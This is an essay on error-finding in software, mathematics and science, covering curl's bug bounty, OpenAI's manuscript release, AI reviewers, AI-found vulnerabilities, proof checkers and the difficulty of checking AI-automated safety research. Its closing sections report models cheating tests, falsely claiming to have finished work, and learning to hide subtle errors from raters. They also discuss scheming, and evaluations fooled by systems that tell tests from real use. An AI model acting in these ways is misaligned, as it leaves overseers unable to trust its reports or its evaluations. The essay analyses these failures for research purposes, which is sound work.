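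Bad reports waste time and, when time is short, crowd out good ones. A team with 100 hours a month for triage might receive 40 reports a month, 8 of them valid, and check them all in 80 hours. If the scheme becomes popular and another 160 reports arrive each month, 2 of them valid, the crowd will find 10 real errors instead of 8, but the team will have time for only 50 of the 200 reports. If it picks them at random, it will reach an average of 2.5 real errors a month. Adding weak reviewers can therefore reduce the number of errors that anybody corrects, even though it can't reduce the number that somebody finds.

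### The end of curl's bug bounty

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. He estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, since phones, cars and televisions all contain it. In April 2019 the project began paying for valid security reports through HackerOne. In late 2024, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg called the bounty an undisputed success. Of the 477 reports received by then, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 (19%) described ordinary bugs, and almost all the rest were wrong.

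The team could dismiss most of the wrong reports within minutes. Stenberg was more worried about long, well-written reports of flaws that did not exist, which could take a long time to disprove. AI systems soon made such reports easy to produce. In July 2025, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", his term for AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all reports were valid.

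Three or four of the seven members of the security team worked on each report for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At that rate, finding one real vulnerability would take 30 to 240 hours, so the two hours per report in the example above is close to curl's lower limit. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

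The team could have given priority to people who had been right before. By late 2024 it had paid 69 rewards to 27 people, five of whom had earned 44. But reports from newcomers would then wait longest, and Maillart and colleagues found that bounty programmes depend on newcomers for many of their finds. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but this did little to help curl because anyone can open a new account.

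Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. He gives three reasons in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026): AI slop was exhausting the team, reports that looked human had also got worse, and many reporters seemed more interested in arguing that their finding was critical than in helping to fix it. He hoped that removing the money would give people less incentive to invent flaws, and believed that the best reporters would keep sending reports. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people with real findings.

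Stenberg suspected that the bounties were a large part of the problem. They can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in reports. He did not know why curl attracted more junk reports than they did.

The number of reports fell sharply at first. The project had moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for hosting code, but GitHub emailed confidential reports and offered no way to publish rejected ones. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem from then on, although almost every report now involved AI. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because the AI tools people use to find flaws were changing too.

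The good reports then overwhelmed the team. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team has to confirm each real flaw, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project.

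When a higher share of reports is valid, finding each real error takes less work, but the total work still grows with the number of reports, and h/v doesn't count the work of repairing the error. The flaws taking up this time were fairly minor. Curl had not announced a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. In his weekly letter of 11 April 2026, Stenberg says that more than twenty other open-source projects told him they were seeing the same increase in decent reports, and that very few reporters help with a repair. His poll was informal, but its results agree with what Bai and colleagues found about the Linux kernel's maintainers.

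Curl had much less trouble with code contributions from outsiders. About 200 automated checks run on each contribution, and nobody on the team has to look at it until it passes. A security report is mostly an argument in words, so a person has to read it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a similar load on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in a public repository. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results but gave no one outside the company access to the model.

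About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers of those papers mainly have to check that the code proves the right statement, but for the others, someone has to follow the argument. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a guide to the theoretical computer science and related papers in the release, and it repeats at the top the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

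OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI's log of changes also lists 14 revisions. A revision can be anything from a corrected misprint to a new argument, so the count is a poor measure of how many serious errors there were.

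It is not clear who found the sign error. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date 18 September in its file name, so the error probably went unnoticed at OpenAI for more than two weeks, yet it was found within a day of publication. That suggests an outside reader found it, but OpenAI's staff or models may have kept checking after the release. The episode can't be counted as a success for open scrutiny without knowing who found the error.

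The three withdrawals out of 722, or 0.4%, count only the errors somebody had noticed after one day, so this is not the collection's error rate. Roughly 400 manuscripts had no proof code. If a specialist needs 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. Many would take far longer, and only a few people may know each subject well enough to check it. Until those people have read the papers, a lack of further withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

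Within three weeks of the public release, mathematicians were organising to improve the manuscripts. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, wrote that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They set up a public site where anyone from students to professors can help rewrite the papers, and asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field.

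OpenAI said the release would "enable further progress in mathematics". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, it had also defended changes to ten earlier results, from August, as consistent with standard academic practice. Mathematicians do post preprints, find mistakes and post corrected versions, often much more slowly than OpenAI did. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) noted that one mathematician withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it.

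The objection is that a release on this scale leaves the checking to other people. A mathematician who posts a preprint has usually worked on it for months and will be embarrassed if it is wrong, so her colleagues can assume that she has checked it carefully. They also need much less time to read it than she needed to write it. With an AI model, the proof takes less work to produce than to check. OpenAI said that the average result needed a fraction of the computing power it had spent on an earlier problem. Every unformalized proof still needs a specialist's time, which OpenAI isn't paying for. A referee who gets stuck on a human author's proof can ask the author what a step means, but mathematicians outside OpenAI can't ask the model.

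An advisory group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but rejected this request, saying it needs such tests to develop better tools for mathematics and science. Both sides could get some of what they want if developers released results only as fast as they could supply machine-checked proofs, since the developers would then do most of the checking. Mathematicians would still have to work out what the results mean.

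### arXiv's limit on submissions

Some institutions have started to limit how much anyone can send them. arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post papers, usually before peer review. Its volunteer moderators only decide whether a paper is suitable for the site, a much lighter check than refereeing, but they are still struggling to keep up. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

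On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month across all fields. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that practical constraints used to limit how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that limit. AI tools have removed it. She calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

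The limit treats a careful author with three good papers more harshly than a careless one with two bad ones. Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, and points out that rejected papers count towards an author's total. The limit may also be easy to get around. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting.

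Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. A limit on submissions per person can't hold down the total if more people submit papers, though the total might have risen further without it. Authors who have to choose may also send their better work, which a count of submissions wouldn't show.

### Why journals are slow to correct papers

The curl team can fix its own software, and OpenAI can withdraw its own manuscripts. But a reader who finds an error in a journal article has to convince other people, most of whom have little to gain from agreeing with her.

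José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós (2023) examined 17,244 papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer. They sorted the comments by type of problem and looked for any notice from the journal, such as a correction or a retraction. Only 21.5% of the papers whose problems seemed to deserve a notice had received one. The researchers could not investigate every complaint, so some of the critics may have been wrong, but nearly four fifths of them are unlikely to have been.

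In another project, the critics were specialists and their complaints were easy to verify. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals with the plans the investigators had registered beforehand. In 58 trials, the published outcomes did not properly match the plan, for example because the investigators had left out a result they had promised to report. The team wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Even a published letter is only a partial correction, because the paper itself stays unchanged.

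A journal that wants to correct its papers can do much better. Elisabeth Bik worked with the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* to examine the images in 960 of its articles. They found problems in 59, which led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions, while the journal took no action on the other 13. Each case took the staff an average of six hours. When the journal began screening accepted papers before printing them, a problem took only about half an hour to resolve, since authors waiting for publication have good reason to answer quickly.

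Retractions usually take years. Grant Steen and colleagues (2013) found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction for 2,047 retracted papers. That average includes the time before anybody noticed a problem, so the journals were not responsible for all of the delay. It also leaves out papers that journals should have retracted but never did.

Authors have reasons to resist a retraction. Their jobs and grants may depend on the paper, and many people take a retraction as a sign of fraud even when the mistake was honest. Editors are often part-time and can't inspect a laboratory's records, so they ask the authors' university to investigate. The university has its own reputation to protect, and lawyers may become involved. Some delays don't come from the authors. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions a case in which the publisher Elsevier was still investigating a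 year after allegations of plagiarism, although the author had asked for a retraction.

Critics have little reason to persist in seeking corrections. David Allison and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2016 how they had tried to get more than two dozen papers corrected. One journal asked for about $1,700 to consider their criticism as a submission, and another from the same publisher asked for about $2,100 to print a letter. Bug bounty programs, by contrast, may pay people who report flaws.

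Even a retraction may not reach the people who relied on the paper. Jodi Schneider and colleagues tracked citations of a clinical trial of omega-3 fatty acids that a journal had retracted in 2008 because its data were false. Of the 112 later citations they could read in context, 107 did not mention the retraction. Some citing authors may have copied the reference from an older article or used a copy of the paper saved before 2008, neither of which would have included the retraction notice.

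## AI systems as reviewers

Many published papers and much open code go unexamined because nobody has the time or a reason to look. AI systems can now review a paper for less than a dollar, so journal editors and curious readers can have almost anything read closely. How useful these reviews are depends on which errors the systems miss and how many of their complaints are false.

### Errors planted for AI reviewers

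Planted-error studies can test AI reviewers in the same way they test human ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors were false statements, faulty statistics, or omissions of something a reader needs, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. He then compared eleven systems: nine versions of general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two commercial review services.

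The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors and cost about 30 cents per paper. The weakest caught 30. All the general models together caught 91, and the two services raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the notes on preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a careful reader would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and shown only the ones that worked.

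The 71% score can't be compared directly with the 30% of major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found, because nobody has given both groups the same errors. The score also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy for the models that he had to replace it with a harder one. An AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the results himself.

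Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most of them weren't about a planted error. Some probably identified real flaws in the original papers, and others were probably wrong. An author who spent five minutes on each of 51 comments, the average per paper, would need more than four hours, over twice as long as the BMJ's reviewers spent on a paper.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same top score on papers from eight fields, including genomics and mathematics. The best system, OpenAIReview, reads a paper one passage at a time and checks each passage against a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5 it caught 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when the researchers asked the same model to review the whole paper at once.

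OpenAIReview caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign. The missing square root in the fertiliser paper is an error of this kind.

### Why more copies add so little

If the eleven systems in Litvak's study had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them missed a given error would be the product of their miss rates:

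0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error only about 0.015 times in 100, on average. Instead, all eleven missed seven errors in 100, more than 400 times as many. Two independent systems as good as the best one would have caught 92, so the eleven together did only slightly better than two such systems would have.

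Nguyen and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Their six models together missed 16.7% of the errors, but they would have missed only 0.7% if each model's misses had been independent of the others'.

This doesn't prove that the systems share a blind spot, because the same thing happens if some errors are very hard to find. Some planted errors may also not be errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand, they judged 33 to be genuine, five ambiguous and two not errors. A system that rightly ignores a harmless change is still scored as missing an error.

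Litvak's seven are better evidence of a blind spot, because they are all of one kind. He also cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying what someone had deleted from a document, even when they also had the original. If none of the models can notice such omissions, adding more models won't help.

Running the same model again helped even less than combining different ones. Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers, and the repeats found no additional errors. He didn't vary the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, which might have made some difference.

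Human referees repeat one another less than AI reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models. The researchers also paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from human referees.

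Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews contained about four points each and the human ones about nine. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81, or 11%. But the AI reviews' 21% is close to the maximum for lists of four, and the human reviews' 3% is far below the maximum for lists of nine, so the AI reviewers still repeated one another much more than the human reviewers did.

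About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing a referee had written, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the referees' points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those on matters such as a paper's novelty. An editor with three referees would therefore probably gain a good deal from adding one AI reviewer and much less from adding a second.

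The individual AI reviews were good. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of each model's criticisms to be correct, compared with 92% for the referee they rated highest on each paper and 79% for the one they rated lowest. GPT-5.2 did better than the top referee on a stricter test, with 60% of its criticisms judged correct, important and well supported, against 48% of the referee's. The AI models could make at most five points per paper, which probably helped their scores by keeping out trivial ones.

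### Mistakes in published papers

AI systems can also estimate how many natural errors get past referees. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS and two other leading machine learning venues. The checker looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong calculation, an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removed likely false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers.

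The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To estimate how much the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because the checker had flagged something potentially serious in all 60 papers, and because the 60% comes from planted errors rather than natural ones.

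Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead a reader. In one paper on optimal control, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

All these papers had passed expert review, which confirms that a panel's acceptance of a paper doesn't guarantee that its mathematics is correct. The study doesn't show what share of mistakes referees detect, because nobody knows how many they caught before publication, and a referee may reasonably ignore a wrong equation number. The papers were also free to read online, some since 2018, and the mistakes were still there. Checking the whole collection cost under $1,250, or less than 50 cents a paper.

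Sorting such flags takes far less work than sorting the reports curl received in 2025. If each report takes h hours to assess, an expert spends about 1.2h hours per real mistake when 83% are valid and 20h hours when only 5% are. But only 27% of the flags in the checked sample were both real and substantive, so finding a substantive mistake takes about 3.7h hours.

### Old flaws in open code

AI systems have also found flaws in programs that people have been reading for decades. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL disclosed 12 vulnerabilities and released fixes for them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits all 12 to researchers at AISLE, a security company, with one credited jointly to someone outside the company. The list doesn't mention AI, but AISLE says its AI system discovered all 12 and its staff then validated them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes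 the company's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that were assigned numbers in the public catalogue in 2025.

OpenSSL's list gives the affected versions but not when the flaws entered the code. Three of the 12 flaws were in version 1.0.2, released in 2015, and may be older. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* dates some of the flaws to 1998, whereas the average recorded vulnerability in OpenSSL lasted about seven years.

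OpenSSL rated ten of the 12 flaws as low severity and only one as high. The high-severity flaw was not among the oldest, since it affected only version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions. In a mistake similar to Heartbleed, the code copied a value from an incoming message into a fixed amount of space without checking that it would fit.

OpenSSL repaired another 18 vulnerabilities in June, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI*. OpenSSL's advisory credits Thai Duong of the security company Calif with finding the one high-severity flaw, in collaboration with Anthropic and its model Claude. OpenSSL could keep using memory after releasing it, the type of flaw that Chromium OS reviewers tended to miss. The flaw affected versions as old as 1.0.2.

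Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that its developers' long-running audit had missed. Computers number the bytes they send over the internet, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived so that the sender knows what is missing. OpenBSD has supported these reports since 1998. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the code checked the end of each reported range but not its start.

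An attacker could report a start about 2^31 bytes from the real data. The arithmetic then overflowed, so the start seemed to lie both before the gap and after the last byte received. The program deleted its only record of a gap, tried to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

OpenBSD (2026) published a patch on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced the find, and confirmed that such packets could crash the system. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the developers labelled the patch a reliability fix and that it took only three lines of code. Plura thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. The flaw was unusually old and subtle, but much less harmful than Heartbleed.

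The same model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had been exploitable since 2010. It appeared only if a video frame was divided into 65,536 slices, and real videos use a handful. Years of fuzzing had not exposed it. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Repetition had added nothing in Litvak's study, where every run read the same ten papers. It worked here because Anthropic asked each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file. The copies could also run the program to check suspected problems. Extra copies of a model are therefore useful for covering more material, but once one copy has read a passage carefully, the others are likely to miss the same things.

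Different searchers now often find the same flaw. OpenSSL received reports of at least four of the 18 June flaws (22%) from two or more separate parties, compared with about 9% of flaws in Chromium's stable versions. Four parties reported one of the four between 12 March and 28 May, before OpenSSL published the repair on 9 June. AISLE and Anthropic had also independently found a flaw that OpenSSL repaired in April. Some of the June finders may not have used AI, and slow repairs give others more time to find the same flaw. But if similar tools lead people to the same parts of the code, each additional searcher adds less, and attackers with such tools may be looking there too.

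### Panels or the public?

AI helps open scrutiny most by reading work that might otherwise go unread. Panels need this help less because their members have already agreed to read the work. A single enthusiast can now use AI to examine thousands of public papers, but somebody still has to decide to do it. OpenSSL's code had been public for more than 25 years when AISLE began its analysis in August 2025. The flaws came to light, as Heartbleed had, because a company paid for the search.

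A crowd that relies on AI may also be less varied than it looks. If a thousand readers give a paper to the same model, their reports will probably resemble Litvak's repeated runs. The public keeps its advantage only if people use different systems or add their own knowledge. A panel can arrange this variety deliberately, for example by combining two unrelated models with a statistician and a specialist assigned to look for what the paper leaves out.

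Expert panels may also get better AI tools than outside reviewers have. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Few people could therefore use the model to search OpenBSD's code, even though the code was public.

AISLE disputes that models like Mythos are necessary. It says that open models can produce the same results for as little as a six-hundredth of the computing cost, and that its co-founder's free tool found real flaws in the related operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD after Mythos had scanned them. AISLE and the developer of Mythos both have products to promote. Even if a cheap tool finds flaws that a stronger one missed, it may not find everything the stronger one did.

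Outsiders can't yet check most of Anthropic's results. The company reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities in April 2026, but maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of its finds, and describing the others would have helped attackers. For some of them, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that is computed from a document and changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic releases the document, readers can confirm that it existed in April. Until then, they have to trust the company about what it contains.

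The low share of repaired flaws also shows that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic paid security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers, which limited the number of reports maintainers received but slowed disclosure. Across 198 reviewed reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

Triage is much easier when a machine can confirm the error. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, so nobody had to rely on the AI model's judgment that a fault was real. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers, and all were real.

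### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a similar tool, the proof checker, for showing that an argument is correct. In Lean, for example, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a fixed list of rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

The author can find the proof by any method, including using an AI model that often makes mistakes. Even if the model produces a million lines that nobody understands, Lean's kernel checks each one. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, which has only a few thousand lines, and the computer that runs it, but not the model or the many other programs that help to write proofs. Several people have written independent versions of the kernel, and checking a proof with more than one may reveal a bug.

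Such a checker removes the problem that kept the referees from certifying the Kepler proof. It also makes the number of reviewers almost irrelevant for checking the steps of a proof, since after one successful run, more reviewers would find no errors in them. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code of this kind.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. Suppose she wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. She could correctly write that for every number n there is a p such that p is greater than n and both p and p + 2 are prime. But suppose she writes instead that for every n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

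The second statement is trivially true because p can be 0. Zero is never greater than n, so the condition after "if" is never met and nothing remains to prove. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the proof had settled a question about primes.

The definitions need the same care. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something unexpected. A theorem can also depend on an extra assumption that the author added as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, but a person has to judge whether they are acceptable. Open scrutiny suits these checks because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and anyone who spots a mistake can point to the line.

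Few claims about the safety of AI systems can be stated as theorems. In the fertiliser trial, a proof checker could confirm the formula for the standard error and expose the missing square root, but it couldn't check whether the team weighed the crop correctly or chose comparable plots. A claim that a model doesn't deceive its users likewise depends on observations of its behaviour. To turn it into a theorem, someone would also need an exact definition of deception and a mathematical description of every situation in which people might use the model.

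Proof is more promising for narrower claims. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program never lets an AI agent open a forbidden file, or that a small neural network's output stays within a certain range. But such a proof covers only the program and the conditions in its statement. People still have to judge whether forbidding those files would prevent the harm they worry about.

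## Why safety research done by AI is hard to check

People who review safety research by AI agents mostly assess experiments rather than proofs. Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated researchers illustrate the kind of work they review.

### What the agents produced

In the April study, where weak models taught stronger ones, the agents developed their best method on chat tasks. When Anthropic applied it to other subjects, it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse, which nobody could have predicted from the chat scores alone.

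Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how the August study worked. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. After other agents had surveyed the literature, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 went through the same loop in parallel:

1. Propose: the agent reads the survey and a ranking of earlier attempts, chooses a training method, and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
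2. Check: AI monitors compare the code with the paper and reject methods that break the rules, for example by copying a stronger model's answers.
3. Train: the agent's program trains a small model for about half an hour.
4. Score: a separate program tests the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
5. Share: the result goes to a forum that all five agents can read.

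The loop ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

share closed = (result after − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

A model that went from 40% honest answers to 85% would have closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between it and a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third therefore scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

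| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States under pressure what it has elsewhere treated as false | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
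| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

The 82% for deception comes from a single run. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to work out an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. The two best human proposals closed 68% and 51% of the gap. Those two scores are enough to produce the 20% average across six proposals, so the other four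 must have scored about zero, as any proposal does if it fails to improve one of the benchmarks. The agents needed almost ten hours of trial and error to outscore the best human proposal.

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks, and the improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5's corrections closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released version.

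Carlsmith expects people to evaluate this kind of empirical work reasonably well. Anyone who doubts a score can train the model again and repeat the test.

### Clear-cut and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are worried about fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, which lack clear criteria and on which competent judges may disagree. They distinguish these from crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anybody can define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because several reviewers may approve the same mistake.

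Producing an overall safety assessment involves such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues define the assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. It could be a long risk report or one person's judgement. Either way, it should be calibrated. If a developer assigns a 1% risk of scheming to each of many systems, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming.

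Assessors have to decide how much they can infer from the available tests about behaviour that nobody can safely test. Researchers can measure honesty with a questionnaire, or study a weaker model they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but they still have to judge what the results imply for a more capable system in real use. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one number.

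In most sciences, experience corrects poor judgement, but *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, observe the outcome and revise their views.

Bowkis and colleagues expect honest mistakes and shortcuts to be enough to cause problems, even if the agents are not sabotaging the research, and point to current models for examples. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they predict that errors will become harder to catch. They have not measured how many errors get past reviewers of AI safety research today.

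### Ten tests with a common assumption

Combining results is difficult because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a new system, and each has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, a dangerous system passes all ten with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

But suppose all ten tests assume that the system can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, every test gives a misleading result, so a dangerous system passes all ten at least 5% of the time. That is 500 million times as often as it would if the tests failed independently.

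Each test on its own is exactly as reliable as before. Half of its 10% chance of misleading comes from the shared assumption and the other half from causes of its own, which mislead it about 5.3% of the time when the assumption is true. For n tests,

P(all mislead) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^n

This gives a risk of 10% with one test, 5.3% with two and 5.0% with ten. The second test nearly halves the risk, but the other eight barely reduce it further.

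Suppose a safe system always passes, and the developer thought beforehand that the system had a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the ten tests were independent, ten passes would reduce that chance to about one in 40 billion. Because the tests share an assumption, the correct figure is about one in 80. The developer can't detect the mistake from the results, because ten passes look the same whether or not the tests are independent. An eleventh test with the same assumption would hardly help, but one without it, and with the same 10% chance of misleading, would cut the chance that a dangerous system passes every test from 5% to 0.5%.

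Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. Every paper could be correct given its stated assumptions, and an assessment based on them would still be far too confident. Some shared assumptions are easy to notice, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved. An assumption can also stop being true. If a new system learns to influence its own training, the argument of every paper that assumed this wouldn't happen fails at once.

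### Would outsiders catch the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-produced research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Nobody seems to have tested whether outside reviewers would catch more of these errors than a developer's own staff, so any answer has to be inferred from other kinds of review. Bowkis and colleagues propose a study in which one team gets an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Giving the same papers to both the developer's staff and outside reviewers could provide evidence about which group catches more.

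Safety research done by AI is hard to check partly because developers train agents on human approval. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so the agent learns to avoid those and keeps making the ones they miss. Suppose an agent would make 100 errors before this training, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 58 in all. If training removes exactly those 58, 6 obvious and 36 subtle errors remain. Reviewers who catch each kind at the same rate as the raters will find only about 9 of the remaining 42, or 21%, down from 58%. The research has improved, since these reviewers now miss 33 errors instead of 42, but finding few errors is much weaker evidence that few are left.

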